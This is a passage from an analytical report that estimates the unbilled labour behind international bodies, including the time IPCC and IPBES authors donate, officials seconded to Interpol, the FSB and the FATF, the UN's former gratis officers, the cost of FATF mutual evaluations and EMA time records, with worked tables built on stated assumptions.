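| $99,000 (inflation and the 50 percent allowance) | 7.7–15.3 |
| $180,600 (a UN programme officer) | 14.0–28.0 |

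The last row is a replacement cost, and it probably overstates what a new body would pay. The UN has to attract staff to move abroad, so a body that hired locally could spend less. Full-time staff might also need fewer hours than hundreds of people who fit the work around other jobs. Even so, $4 million would be far too little to budget for hiring the experts.

The price differs by a factor of five between the cheapest and most expensive rows, while the assumed hours differ only by a factor of two. Most of the uncertainty would therefore remain even if we settled how hard people work, which is the subject of much of the argument about donated time.

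### How much time IPCC authors give

IPBES assumes that its experts donate 10 to 20 percent of their working time, or 22 to 44 days in a 220-day year, but cites no survey to support this. The IPCC asks similar people to do similar work, so the time its authors spend is a useful check on that assumption.

The InterAcademy Partnership (2025), a network of science academies, advised candidates for the IPCC's seventh assessment, now under way, on how much time the work would take. A coordinating lead author, who runs a chapter, should expect to give two and a half to three months over three years. Authors also have to attend four week-long meetings. Together these take 66 to 75 working days, or 10 to 11 percent of the three years. Review editors, who check that authors deal properly with reviewers' comments, should expect to give 15 to 20 days a year, or 7 to 9 percent.

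These figures support the low end of IPBES's range more than the high end. But they are what candidates were told before starting, and they leave out regular online meetings and the final session at which governments approve the summary. The work can also continue after governments approve a report. For the physical science report in the sixth assessment, authors first met in June 2018 and governments approved the report in August 2021, but many authors were still checking it in the months up to July 2022.

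The glaciologist Richard Alley, a former IPCC author, gave a looser figure of hundreds of hours in the 2025 Inside Climate News article *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work*. The 66 to 75 days above come to between 530 and 600 hours, which is consistent with his figure. Neither account includes a separate figure for ordinary lead authors, who outnumbered coordinating lead authors by more than five to one in the physical science report. If most of them gave less time, the average could fall below 10 percent.

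The largest source on workload is a survey by Connors, Pirani and colleagues (2023), *IPCC Working Group I Sixth Assessment Report Authors' Survey*. They worked for or led the group that produced the physical science report, and 152 of the report's 234 authors and review editors replied. To show how the workload has grown, they report that between the fourth assessment in 2007 and the sixth in 2021, the climate literature grew by more than 500 percent, review comments by more than 260 percent and author teams by 140 percent.

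The last of those percentages needs correcting. Tandon's counts show that the group had 165 authors for the fourth assessment and 233 for the sixth, a rise of about 40 percent, so the new team was 140 percent of the size of the old one. If the other two percentages are also ratios, papers per author rose about three and a half times and comments per author nearly doubled. If they are increases, both grew even faster.

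Authors' hours need not rise in proportion to the number of papers, because authors can read selectively or rely on published reviews. They have less control over the time spent on comments, because the IPCC requires a written response to every one. Authors complained about having to merge spreadsheets by hand and answer comments on passages they had since rewritten. Some of this is clerical work that an assistant or better software could do, and at replacement cost it would be priced lower than scientific judgment.

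Interview studies describe the same pressure. Every author interviewed for *Inside the IPCC* (O'Reilly, Vardy and De Pryck, 2024) spoke about the challenge of the workload. *The Reality of IPCC Authors in the 6th Assessment Cycle* (Day and Meadows, 2026) attributes part of the time pressure to the difficulty of summarising a large literature in teams scattered around the world. Authors described the work to Tandon as "intense" and "unsustainable". These accounts are good evidence of strain, but they can't be converted into hours.

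A head count is also a poor guide to who did the work. One coordinating lead author told O'Reilly and colleagues that some people in the chapter "did zero work" while outside contributors did more than the official authors. Multiplying the number of listed authors by 10 percent therefore includes time that some of them never gave and omits the work of outside contributors. The survey by Connors and colleagues probably understates the problem, since they suspect that authors who dropped out did not answer it. Having a few hundred authors log their hours for a year, as staff at some medicines agencies do, would provide better evidence than another round of interviews.

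### A rough price for the IPCC's unpaid labour

The IPCC announced 664 authors for the three main reports of its seventh assessment. Under IPBES's formula, their time is worth $3.5–6.9 million a year. This figure is an illustration, not an IPCC estimate, and has all the weaknesses of the $52,000 salary it relies on. If priced at the cost of a UN programme officer, the same time would be worth $12–24 million a year. For comparison, the IPCC's trust fund spent about $8 million in 2025.

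The 664 do not include contributing authors, who supply passages or figures on particular subjects without attending the main author meetings. The physical science report of the sixth assessment had 615 contributing authors, of whom 439 were not already authors in any of the three working groups. That is nearly twice the size of the official team. If each of these 439 gave one week, their work would be worth about $0.5 million at IPBES's salary. Similar numbers in the other two groups would bring the total to $1.6 million for the whole assessment, or about $0.5 million a year over three years.

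Chapter scientists are usually early-career researchers who compile drafts, track references and keep documents in order. One coordinating lead author told Connors and colleagues that the chapter team could not have managed without its two chapter scientists, and that the IPCC needs to find funding for them in future. Each working group's report has 12 to 18 chapters, according to O'Reilly and colleagues. A half-time chapter scientist for each chapter, at the same $52,000 salary, would cost $0.9–1.4 million a year across the three reports.

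There are far more reviewers than authors, but each reviewer gives much less time. IPBES's assessment of business and biodiversity received 6,000 comments. If each took 15 minutes to write, reviewers spent 1,500 hours writing them, worth about $44,000 at IPBES's salary. Reading the drafts probably took several times as long. Reviewers' time would still be a small part of the total, unless many of them read whole reports closely.

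Technical support units are a larger item, and their staff are paid, mostly by host governments. The units train authors, run meetings, manage drafts and comments, and help design figures. The IPCC's 2025 list of hosts includes China and France for the physical science group, the Netherlands and Singapore for impacts, and Malaysia, the United States and Germany for ways of limiting climate change. Japan and Pakistan host the unit for greenhouse gas inventories.

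Japan's payments are the best available price for one of these units because they pass through the trust fund. They ranged from CHF 980,850 to CHF 1,377,150 a year between 2014 and 2024. At about CHF 1 million each, four units would cost CHF 4 million ($4.6 million) a year. The true figure could be much higher, since the working groups produce much longer reports than the inventory task force and two governments often share a unit.

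| Unbilled labour, per year | Assumption | $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Authors and review editors | 664 people, 10–20 percent of a year | 3.5–6.9 |
| Contributing authors | about 1,300 people, one week each over three years | 0.5 |
| Chapter scientists | 36–54 people, half-time | 0.9–1.4 |
| Technical support units | four at CHF 1 million | 4.6 |
| Total | | 9.5–13.4 |

On these assumptions, unbilled labour costs more than everything the trust fund pays for. Some costs may be counted twice, because a support unit or its host may employ chapter scientists, and the trust fund's revised 2025 budget included money for Malaysia's unit. The table also leaves out reviewers, the scientists who lead the working groups, and authors of the special report on cities, and these omissions probably outweigh any double counting.

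IPBES's support units are much smaller than Japan's. Each costs about $300,000 a year if the host matches the trust fund's typical allowance. IPBES keeps an assessment's unit open for six months after governments approve the report. A half share from the host is only an average, and actual contributions vary widely. In 2022, Norway gave $300,000 to the unit for capacity-building and UNESCO gave $150,000 to the one for indigenous and local knowledge, while the UNEP centre that hosted the unit for policy tools gave $30,400.

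### Who bears the cost

The IPCC does not pay its authors. If a university reduces an author's teaching to make time for the work, the university bears the cost, and its students may be affected too. Otherwise, the author has to fit the chapter in around a full job. O'Reilly and colleagues found that some authors, especially in the United States and Europe, received relief from teaching or administrative work. Authors at institutions that could not afford this did their IPCC work on top of their usual workload.

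Alley told Inside Climate News that an IPCC report represented "a lot of lost sleep and missed milestones at home". No employer paid for those hours, so an estimate that counted only employers' contributions would assign no value to the work authors did at night.

IPBES's single average salary doesn't reflect the difference between rich and poor institutions. Using local pay instead would make a week of a scientist's time in a low-income country look cheap, even though the scientist's university may have nobody else to teach the course. Authors can also have to pay some costs themselves. O'Reilly and colleagues interviewed an African author who had to fly to another city to apply for a visa and, during the pandemic, bought mobile data every other day to follow long online meetings. Others from the poorest countries had to decide whether to spend their savings on taking part.

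National governments pay for most authors' travel, so it does not appear in the IPCC's headline budget, but the IPCC's trust fund often pays for authors from developing countries. The share of authors from developing and emerging economies has risen to 51 percent in the seventh assessment, which moves some travel costs into the IPCC's accounts even if the number of trips stays the same.

Authors also gain status, meet collaborators and often publish papers with people from their chapter. One told O'Reilly and colleagues that "my university president now knows who I am". People who compete for an unpaid post must expect it to be worth their while, which is a good reason to doubt that authors lose as much as the opportunity cost suggests. A sceptic could argue that these benefits should be deducted from the cost, but they do not reduce the labour that goes into a report, and a new panel with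 less prestige might have to pay for work that the IPCC gets in exchange for its reputation.

### What happens when a donor leaves

The United States was long the IPCC's largest source of cash, giving CHF 53.4 million between 1989 and mid-2025. That was about 30 percent of all contributions, excluding Japan's payments for its support unit and some American money for translation and publishing. The United States stopped paying once before, in 2017, after giving CHF 1.96 million in 2016. Other donors made up the difference. Their recorded contributions rose from CHF 2.4 million to CHF 4.6 million, with large increases from Britain, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland, although some of that money was pledged in 2017 and arrived later.

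Other donors did not fill the gap left by the United States in 2025. Together they gave about CHF 3.8 million, the same as in 2024, assuming the United States gave nothing in the second half of the year, as in the first.

American scientists kept contributing their time to the IPCC after US funding ended. The State Department cancelled the official process for nominating US authors, so the American Geophysical Union, a scientific society, and ten universities with IPCC observer status set up their own in early 2025. The IPCC chose 46 American researchers for the three main reports. Their time is worth $0.2–0.5 million a year under IPBES's formula, probably an underestimate given American salaries.

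Inside Climate News reports that 210 US scientists worked on the fifth assessment. The number has since fallen to 46, but much of that fall came before 2025. Pamela McElwee, who helped to organise the nominations, said that 46 was as high as the number in the sixth assessment. Tandon's figures suggest a further drop, since about 10 percent of the sixth assessment's more than 700 authors were American. Either way, the federal government's decision cut its cash contributions far more than it cut American participation.

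Others took on the costs. Charities paid for US authors to attend meetings for the special report on cities. The Trump administration dismissed Katherine Calvin as NASA's chief scientist, but she remained co-chair of the working group on limiting climate change, which has 222 scientists. Something similar happened during the first Trump administration, when Patrick Gonzalez, the National Park Service's science adviser, took part in the sixth assessment through the University of California and paid his own travel costs after the government refused to.

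The effect on the support unit is harder to see. The IPCC's list for the first half of 2025 still names the United States as a host for the group that Calvin co-chairs, but it gives no values, so it doesn't show whether the United States was paying for a full office or for almost nothing. The earmarked money for Malaysia's unit in the 2025 budget included American contributions from 2023 and 2024. Once those are spent, the unit will have less money unless other donors replace them.

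In January 2026 the US government announced that it would leave both the IPCC and IPBES. It had given IPBES between $495,000 and $750,000 a year from 2018 to 2021. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that the Democratic Republic of the Congo asked members at the February 2026 IPBES plenary to consider the financial consequences of the withdrawal. For IPBES too, the loss of cash is easier to measure than any loss of experts.

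Donated time can also be lost when individual experts stop contributing. The IPCC usually replaces authors who stop contributing with people of similar expertise from the same region, but Connors and colleagues found little established practice for dealing with those who gradually stop partway through. The remaining authors take on the missing work, often with help from contributing authors and chapter scientists. Unlike the loss of a cash donor, which shows in the accounts within a year, the loss of an author may only mean longer hours for the rest of the chapter team.

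## Seconded officials

A seconded official is on somebody's payroll, but it can be hard to find out whose, because organisations use the same few terms for quite different arrangements.

### Who pays

In the simplest kind of secondment, the home employer keeps paying the official's salary, and the receiving body pays nothing or only an allowance and some travel. The salary appears in the receiving body's accounts only if that body chooses to put a value on it. In a reimbursed secondment, the official stays on the home payroll but the receiving body repays the employer, so the cost appears in its accounts as ordinary spending.

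UN organisations use "secondment" differently when they exchange staff with each other. Under their common agreement, the receiving organisation normally pays a seconded official, who keeps the right to return to their old job. An official on loan stays under the home organisation's rules, and the two organisations agree on who pays. "Secondment" can therefore mean that the receiving body pays everything or nothing.

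A junior professional officer is an early-career employee whom an international body hires for two or three years with money from a government, usually the officer's own. The government pays the body and the body pays the officer, so the body's accounts normally include the cost as a voluntary contribution.

"Gratis personnel" is the UN's term for people whom governments and others supply free of charge. For costing purposes, they are the same as secondees whose home employers pay their salaries. The IAEA's "cost-free experts" are similar.

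| Arrangement | Who bears the salary | In the body's accounts? |
|---|---|---|
| Secondment paid at home | Home employer | Only if the body values it |
| Reimbursed secondment | Receiving body | Yes |
| Loan | Depends on the agreement | Only the part the body pays or values |
| Junior professional officer | Sponsoring government, through the body | Yes, usually as a voluntary contribution |
| Gratis personnel | Government or other lender | Only if the body values it |
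| Leave from the home employer, with a new contract | Receiving body or its host | Yes |

An organisation can combine these arrangements. In 2024, two of the top managers at Interpol, the international police organisation, were on secondment. Interpol paid €32,000 towards their cost, and their governments provided the rest, which Interpol valued at about €0.4 million. Interpol also holds money that belongs to Japan, €1.0 million at the end of 2024, and uses it to pay the salaries and allowances of Japanese secondees. Like Japan's payments for the IPCC's support unit, this money passes through the organisation without becoming its income.

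### The Financial Stability Board and the FATF

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 25 jurisdictions. Most of its secretariat staff come from those institutions, but few are on loan. Nearly all sign contracts with the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Basel-based bank for central banks that hosts the FSB, and the BIS pays them on its own scale.

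In the year to March 2026, other organisations funded an average of 1.2 of the secretariat's 38 staff, down from 2.5 of 40 the year before, according to the FSB's accounts (2026). The FSB records these staff at their actual cost, or at the average cost for similar jobs if their employer does not supply a figure. Contributions from the two outside organisations, the International Monetary Fund and the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, came to CHF 279,000, less than 2 percent of the FSB's total expenses of CHF 15.2 million.

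The FSB has no money of its own. Its income consists entirely of staff and services that others, mainly the BIS, pay for. It still publishes what most of this costs, but leaves out the offices, computing, accounting and personnel services that the BIS provides free. It also puts no value on the time of its chair, who in March 2026 was Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England.

The FATF relies somewhat more on loaned staff. According to its *Annual Report 2023-2024*, governments had seconded or loaned eight of the secretariat's 68 staff, or 12 percent. The report gives one number for both arrangements and does not state who pays the eight salaries. Governments also lend a separate and much larger group of officials for mutual evaluations.

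The FATF's 2024 budget was €14.3 million, including €10.5 million for staff. Voluntary contributions for particular projects made up 34 percent of the budget, so members' fees covered about €9.5 million. If governments paid all eight seconded officials, the other 60 staff cost an average of €174,000 each. Hiring eight more people at that average would add €1.4 million, or about a tenth, to the budget.

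### Why cost per head is unreliable

An earlier FATF report gave the secretariat's size as 71, including both permanent staff and secondees. AML Intelligence's *FATF grows its budget by €1M to €12.9M last year* put that year's budget at about €12.9 million, including €9.35 million for salaries. Dividing the budget by 71 gives €182,000 per person, and dividing salaries alone gives €132,000, but neither figure is what an employee cost.

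The 71 people include secondees, but the €9.35 million may not include their salaries. The average for the remaining staff was €148,000 if governments paid eight of the 71, or €183,000 if they paid 20. The whole budget is an even worse basis for this average because it also covers travel, rent, interpreters and the OECD's charges for hosting the secretariat.

Comparisons over time have the same problem. Salary spending per head appears to have risen by 17 percent between the two FATF reports, from €132,000 to €154,000. But suppose that governments paid 15 of the 71 staff in the earlier report and eight of the 68 in the later one. The average for the FATF's own employees would then have risen by only 4 percent, from €167,000 to €174,000, and most of the apparent increase would come from having fewer secondees.

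The average cost per head can be misleading even for a body with hardly any secondees, such as the FSB. American citizens have to pay US income tax on their BIS salaries, while their colleagues pay no Swiss tax on theirs, so the BIS reimburses the Americans. This cost the FSB CHF 1.6 million in the year to March 2026, up from CHF 0.5 million the year before. The 2026 cost averages CHF 42,000 across 38 people, but that figure doesn't help a planner estimate what a financial regulator costs.

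### How Interpol counts its secondees

Interpol has 196 member countries and its headquarters are in Lyon. It had 283 seconded officials at the end of 2024 and valued their work that year at €28.4 million, according to Interpol's *Financial Report and Financial Statements 2024*. It valued the buildings it uses rent-free at another €15.2 million. Together these made up €43.6 million, or 20 percent, of its record revenue of €216.5 million. Secondees alone accounted for 13 percent of revenue and 23 percent of the workforce. (Interpol's *Our funding* puts their share of staff slightly higher, at 25 percent.)

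Interpol values each secondee's work at the amount its staff rules set for a post of the same grade and location. Like the IPCC, it records the total as both revenue and expense. This amount is a replacement cost, so it does not reflect what the home police force pays.

The accounts also list the value by country, which makes the effect of the method easy to see.

| Country | Secondees, end of 2024 | Value in 2024 (€) | Membership dues (€) |
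|---|---|---|---|
| France | 19 | 1,852,000 | 3,768,000 |
| United States | 12 | 1,820,000 | 19,076,000 |
| Cameroon | 10 | 700,000 | 41,000 |
| Zimbabwe | 9 | 556,000 | 36,000 |
| Finland | 1 | 89,220 | 391,000 |
| Nepal | 1 | 89,220 | 38,000 |

Finland and Nepal each lent Interpol one officer, and Interpol valued both at €89,220, although police pay differs greatly between the two countries. It gave the same value to single officers from more than ten other countries. For Cameroon and Zimbabwe, which host regional offices, the value of the lent officers is more than fifteen times the countries' dues. Those governments probably spend much less on the officers' salaries than the amounts in the table. But someone planning a similar body needs to know what it would cost to replace the officers, and Interpol would have to pay roughly these amounts if they left.

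Interpol also adjusts for time served. Peru had one secondee at the end of the year, valued at €14,870. That is exactly two-twelfths of €89,220, so the officer had presumably been there for two months. Slovenia had no secondees by December, but Interpol still counts nine months of secondment for it. Multiplying the year-end headcount by a yearly salary would overstate Peru's contribution and omit Slovenia's.

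The average value is about €100,000 per secondee. Interpol's own staff cost roughly €110,000 each, assuming secondees are 23 percent of the workforce. Both figures are based on Interpol's pay scales, so they should be close, and the small gap suggests that the valuation is reasonable.

The figure for free premises is less solid. Interpol values them at market rents, and the largest item by far is its centre in Singapore, at €12.0 million. But the value of its liaison office at the UN in New York rose from €72,000 in 2023 to €2.1 million in 2024, which reflects the basis of the estimate more than any change in the office. That increase accounts for nearly all of the year's rise in the value of free premises. Interpol had budgeted for the office at commercial rents while it negotiated a lease.

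Interpol uses the same accounting standard as the IPCC, but secondees are easier to account for than IPCC authors because they work under Interpol's direction and fill posts with known grades. To copy the method, another body would need only its own pay scale, a list of posts and the months each secondee served.

The result is still incomplete. Every member country runs a National Central Bureau, an office of its own police that handles requests to and from Interpol. The accounts exclude the staff and premises of all 196 bureaus. If each bureau had five officers costing €30,000 a year (both numbers are invented), the total would be €29 million, slightly more than the value of all the secondees. Much of that would be a joint cost, since police forces would need some way of dealing with each other across borders even without Interpol. The accounts also omit the value of the time of the 13 delegates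 on Interpol's executive committee.

### Gratis officers at the United Nations

The United Nations learned in the 1990s that free staff can cause political trouble. By 1993 it had more than 70,000 peacekeepers in the field, several times as many as two years earlier. Its new Department of Peacekeeping Operations in New York had few military planners, so it borrowed serving officers whose governments kept paying them. By the mid-1990s, more than a hundred of these officers did a large part of the department's military planning.

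Most of these officers came from richer countries, because the government lending them had to pay their salaries and living costs in New York. Developing countries objected that this gave wealthy governments more than their share of posts at headquarters. Some of the countries that sent the most troops had little part in planning the missions.

Critics also pointed to the UN Charter, which bars staff from taking instructions from governments and asks the UN to recruit as widely as possible across the world. An officer whose next promotion depended on a defence ministry at home had an obvious reason to please it, even if it never gave instructions.

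In September 1997 the General Assembly adopted resolution 51/243, which asked the Secretary-General to phase out gratis personnel. The UN could still accept them for very specialised work that its own staff could not do, or for urgent, temporary help with a new or expanded task. Junior professional officers could stay. The last of the gratis peacekeeping officers left in early 1999, and the Assembly paid for new posts to take over part of their work.

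The department's staff costs grew in the budget, but part of the increase paid for work that governments had previously supplied for free. Even with the new posts, the department had little slack. In 2000 a UN panel chaired by the Algerian diplomat Lakhdar Brahimi found that headquarters had 32 military officers to plan for and guide 27,000 troops.

Interpol is less exposed to the charge of unequal influence. Nearly ninety countries had officers there at the end of 2024, and France, which lent the most, supplied only 7 percent of them. Interpol also runs a programme that helps fund secondments, which could help poorer members take part. China's Ministry of Public Security sponsors the programme, so it may also give China some say over who takes part.

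### A secretariat with 20 paid staff and 15 secondees

Suppose a small international body employs 20 people and borrows 15 from governments. The numbers below are invented, but the salaries are close to Interpol's.

Each paid employee costs €110,000 a year and stays for eight years. Each secondee costs the home government €100,000 a year, gets a yearly allowance of €15,000 from the body, and stays for three years. The body spends €10,000 on recruiting and moving each new arrival. Interpol's recruitment spending in 2024 works out at about €3,000 per new member of staff, so most of the €10,000 is for the move.

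New arrivals also need time to learn the job. If they work at half speed for their first six months, each arrival loses a quarter of a year's work. With five new secondees a year, the body loses 1.25 years of work annually, and its 15 secondees do the work of 13.75 experienced people. Adding this loss to the total as a separate expense would count it twice, because the salaries already include the slow months. The loss does affect how many employees could replace the secondees. Employees who stay for eight years lose less time to learning, so 14.2 of them would do the same work.

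| Yearly cost (€ thousand) | Published budget | With secondees' salaries | Everyone hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 paid staff | 2,200 | 2,200 | 2,200 |
| Recruiting and moving paid staff | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Secondees' allowances | 225 | 225 | 0 |
| Recruiting and moving secondees | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Secondees' salaries, paid at home | 0 | 1,500 | 0 |
| 14.2 extra employees, including recruitment | 0 | 0 | 1,579 |
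| Total | 2,500 | 4,000 | 3,804 |

The secretariat costs €4.0 million to run, 60 percent more than its published budget. Each of its 35 people costs at least €110,000 a year, but dividing the published budget by 35 gives only €71,000 per person.

If the body hired all its staff directly, its published budget would rise by half, from €2.5 million to €3.8 million. Its members would probably complain, even though the total cost, including what governments spend, would fall by about 5 percent.

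Secondees can cost less than employees. If the home governments paid €50,000 instead of €100,000, the total with secondees would be €3.25 million, well below the cost of hiring. Short terms make secondees more expensive. With one-year secondments, 15 people would arrive every year, and the body would lose a quarter of their work while they learned the job. The secondees would then cost nearly €600,000 a year more than employees who could do the same amount of work.

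The example treats an experienced employee and an experienced secondee as interchangeable, which undervalues secondees in some jobs. A police officer who was investigating ransomware last year may know things that a career official in Lyon has forgotten or never learned. But when a secondee leaves, the body loses contacts and an understanding of old decisions that a handover note can't fully replace. The example accounts for this turnover by assuming that new arrivals work at half speed for six months. That figure is a guess, and a body could improve on it by recording how long new arrivals take to handle a full workload.

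### What the lender gets back

Governments also gain from lending staff. The FATF expects its secondees to return with experience and skills that help their governments fight financial crime, and Interpol offers its secondees international training. A finance ministry about to be evaluated would value an employee who has spent three years helping to run evaluations. On this view, a secondment costs the lending government less than the secondee's salary.

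Governments probably do benefit from the experience their secondees gain, and this matters to a ministry deciding whether to send someone. If the experience is worth a fifth of the salary, the net cost of the 15 secondees to their governments falls from €1.5 million to €1.2 million. But the delivery cost of the secretariat stays at €4.0 million. Paid staff also learn on the job, and employers do not deduct the value of that experience from the wage bill. Similarly, the benefits that IPCC authors get do not reduce the cost of a report.

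The size of the benefit is also uncertain. The FATF and Interpol both have an interest in telling governments that lending staff is worthwhile, and neither puts a figure on the gain. A government could track its former secondees for a few years to see whether they returned and whether their new jobs used what they had learned.

Some of what a lender gains may be influence, which developing countries objected to at the UN. An official inside the secretariat can hear about plans early and may shape a draft before other members see it. The lender might value this influence highly, but the other members lose by it. Deducting its value from a body's cost would make the body look cheaper the more its lenders could steer it.

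Lending an official can also cost the home agency more than the salary. A police force that sends one of its three cybercrime specialists to Lyon loses a third of its cybercrime capacity for three years, and it may not find a replacement willing to take a temporary post. It benefits from the training the officer receives there only if the officer comes back.

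## Assessments carried out by national agencies

Governments can also lend officials without seconding them. The people who assess other countries for the FATF keep their own jobs and do the assessment alongside them over more than a year. They are not on any secretariat staff list, and no secondment agreement records their salaries. There appears to be no published figure for the cost of an evaluation, so an estimate has to start from the number of people and the days they work. The European Medicines Agency has much better figures for similar work because it pays national agencies and had to find out what their work cost.

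### Who does the work in a FATF evaluation

A mutual evaluation tests whether a country has the laws the FATF requires and whether those laws work in practice. The whole process takes up to 18 months, according to FATF's *Mutual Evaluations*. FATF (2024) describes each step in its procedures for the current round, which began in 2024.

Seven months before the assessors visit, the assessed country sends them a completed questionnaire on laws that have changed since its last evaluation, with an account of its money-laundering risks. Three months later it sends evidence, such as statistics and case studies, on 11 outcomes that the FATF expects a good system to achieve. The country pays to train its own officials and must supply its laws in English or French as well as in the original language.

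Other FATF members lend most of the assessors. A team usually has five or six, including at least one expert each in law, finance and law enforcement, and all must first complete a training course. They read what the country submits, question its officials, write the report and defend it before the members. The assessors' employers keep paying them during this work. FATF secretariat staff support the team and draft the annex on the country's laws, and their salaries are already in the FATF's budget.

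The visit takes 13 to 16 working days on average. The assessors spend nine or ten of those days meeting ministries, police, regulators and private firms, and two or three working on the draft. The country gives them an office, protects their meetings from listening devices and provides professional interpreters if they need them.

At least 29 weeks pass between the visit and the debate in the plenary, the meeting of all FATF members. The assessors finish a first draft in about five weeks, the country has four weeks to comment, and the assessors take another four to revise. Three outside reviewers then have three weeks to check the second draft. Normally two come from the FATF and one from another assessing body, and none may come from the same country as an assessor. They can comment but can't change the report. The assessors and the country then meet in person to settle what they can. Every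 delegation receives the draft six weeks before the plenary, which debates it for three or four hours.

Countries usually report on their progress three years after an evaluation. If the evaluation found serious weaknesses, experts from other members check that report. The weakest systems go to a separate review group, whose lead reviewers commit to at least four plenary cycles, or more than a year.

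| Step | Who does the work | Who pays | Type of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing evidence | Assessed country | Assessed country | Compliance |
| Analysis and drafting | Assessors and secretariat | Assessors' employers and the FATF | Delivery |
| Visit: assessors' time | Assessors and secretariat | Assessors' employers and the FATF | Delivery |
| Visit: officials' time, office, interpreters | Assessed country | Assessed country | Compliance |
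| Outside review | Three reviewers | Reviewers' employers | Delivery |
| Plenary debate | All delegations | Members | Delivery |
| Follow-up: progress report | Assessed country | Assessed country | Compliance |
| Follow-up: checking it | Experts from other members | Experts' employers | Delivery |

### A charge for missing assessors

Every FATF member has to supply people for this work. The plenary sets a formula for each member's minimum contribution of assessors, reviewers and follow-up experts. Every two years, the secretariat updates its estimate of how many people are needed, and at least once a year it reports to the plenary on members' contributions.

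Members that have not provided enough people by the time the round ends in June 2031 will have to pay a charge equal to the value of the shortfall. The plenary will set that value, so the FATF will have to put a price on time it now receives free.

If the charge equals the replacement cost and the FATF spends it on hiring assessors, its headline budget will rise while its delivery cost stays about the same, as with the IPCC's new payment to WMO. A charge well below replacement cost would let members cheaply avoid lending their best people, and the FATF would struggle to fill its teams.

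### An estimate for one evaluation

The FATF's procedures give the size of the team, the number of reviewers and the length of the visit. The other day counts in the table are assumptions. Assessors have about 12 weeks for drafting, or 60 working days, split into three blocks, and are assumed to spend between a third and three-quarters of that time on the report. They have about seven months before the visit, of which they are assumed to spend 15 to 40 days on the assessment.

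| Delivery work | People | Days each | Person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training course | 5–6 | 3–5 | 15–30 |
| Analysis before the visit | 5–6 | 15–40 | 75–240 |
| Visit, with two days of travel | 5–6 | 15–18 | 75–108 |
| Drafting and answering comments | 5–6 | 20–45 | 100–270 |
| Face-to-face meeting and plenary | 5–6 | 6–10 | 30–60 |
| Outside review | 3 | 8–15 | 24–45 |
| Reading and debate by other delegations | 40 | 1–2 | 40–80 |
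| Total | | | 359–833 |

At the FATF's average staff cost of €174,000 a year, or €790 a day over 220 days, the time is worth €284,000 to €658,000. If we also assume that each assessor's three trips cost €8,000 in total, travel adds €40,000 to €48,000. The unbilled cost of delivering one evaluation is therefore about €0.3–0.7 million.

This is a replacement cost. If the assessors' employers spend only €400 a day on them, the total falls to €0.2–0.4 million. At the higher price, a member that failed to supply one assessor would owe between €55,000 and €101,000.

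The assessed country's work is harder to estimate because the procedures specify what it must deliver but not how many people must do it. All the numbers in the next table are assumptions for a country with a large financial sector.

| Compliance work | Assumption | Person-days |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating team | 4–10 people, full-time for 18 months | 1,320–3,300 |
| Evidence from other agencies | 15–25 agencies, 60–150 days each | 900–3,750 |
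| Meetings during the visit | 50–150 people, two days each | 100–300 |
| Total | | 2,320–7,350 |

Preparation costs the country about €1.9–5.9 million, with labour priced at €790 a day and another €50,000 to €100,000 for interpreters, translation and security. Both sides' labour is priced at the same daily rate, so the comparison shows how much work each side does. The smallest national effort in this table takes nearly three times as many days as the largest effort by the assessors and everyone else on the delivery side.

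The cost for a small country with few banks could be below this range. Some of the evidence would also be useful to the country's own police and regulators, so the additional cost is lower than the full cost. But the estimate covers only the cost of being evaluated, and leaves out the cost of new laws and what banks spend on checking their customers.

### A year of evaluations beside the FATF's budget

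The FATF normally discusses two or three evaluations at each plenary and holds three plenaries a year, so it completes six to nine evaluations a year.

| € million | One evaluation | Six to nine a year |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors, reviewers and delegations | 0.3–0.7 | 1.9–6.4 |
| Assessed countries' preparation | 1.9–5.9 | 11–53 |

The unbilled delivery work adds 14 to 44 percent to the FATF's 2024 budget of €14.3 million, a much smaller addition than at the IPCC.

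The difference comes mostly from the size of the FATF's secretariat. On these assumptions, the lent assessors, reviewers and delegates together do the work of 10 to 34 full-time people, while the FATF pays about 60 staff. Many of those staff write standards, study new methods of money laundering or support the plenary, so lent officials may still work most of the hours spent on evaluations.

Compliance costs are separate. The countries under evaluation might spend €11 million or €53 million a year on preparation, and either amount would be large compared with the FATF's budget.

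These totals exclude follow-up reports. If each follow-up report takes two to four experts 10 to 20 days, and the FATF handles as many of these reports a year as evaluations, the experts' time is worth €0.1–0.6 million a year. The totals also exclude evaluations by regional bodies that apply the FATF's standards, such as GIABA in West Africa, which runs its own round of evaluations under its own procedures (GIABA, 2026). The IMF or the World Bank is expected to lead about one evaluation of a FATF member a year, which moves some of the cost into their budgets.

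### Time records at the European Medicines Agency

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) evaluates medicines that companies want to sell across the EU. National medicines agencies provide most of the scientists. For each application, one of EMA's scientific committees appoints a member as rapporteur to lead the evaluation, often with a second as co-rapporteur. These members' national agencies do the assessment.

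Companies pay EMA a fee, and EMA passes part of it to the national agencies. In 2017, EMA had revenue of €317.4 million and paid the national agencies €114.7 million of it, according to the European Commission's *Evaluation of the European Medicines Agency's fee system* (2019). For most procedures, the two lead agencies shared half of the full fee, however long the work took. The EU's auditors repeatedly asked for payments based on real costs, but those costs were unknown.

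In March 2014, the management board of the European Medicines Agency (EMA), on which every member state has a seat, set up a group to find out how much this work cost. Staff at EMA and the national agencies recorded the hours they spent on each kind of procedure, mostly during 2016, with separate figures for scientific and administrative staff. The records covered the great majority of procedures.

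Hours alone do not give a cost, so the research organisation RAND Europe surveyed 47 national agencies for the Commission in 2017. It asked about salaries, overheads, staff numbers and working hours. Thirty agencies replied, and between them they did 95 percent of the national work for EMA. Dunkerley, Smith and Sussex (2019), in *Study for the Evaluation of the EMA Fee System*, describe the model that combined the two sets of data. For each agency and kind of procedure, the calculation was:

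yearly cost = average hours per procedure × the agency's hourly cost × number of procedures

The hours were an average across all agencies, while the hourly cost was each agency's own and included a share of its overheads. The model put everything into one "typical year" because a procedure can span two calendar years and EMA may pay for it in a third.

National agencies recorded an average of 507 hours on each application for a generic medicine (a copy of one already on the market), and EMA's staff recorded 272, according to figures in the Council of the EU's *Written contributions from delegations*. The national agencies' hours made up 65 percent of the total and equalled more than a quarter of one person's working year.

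For the typical year, the Commission compared what procedures cost national agencies with what EMA paid them.

| € million | Cost to national agencies | Payment from EMA |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines for people | 83.1 | 89.2 |
| Veterinary medicines | 4.2 | 2.8 |
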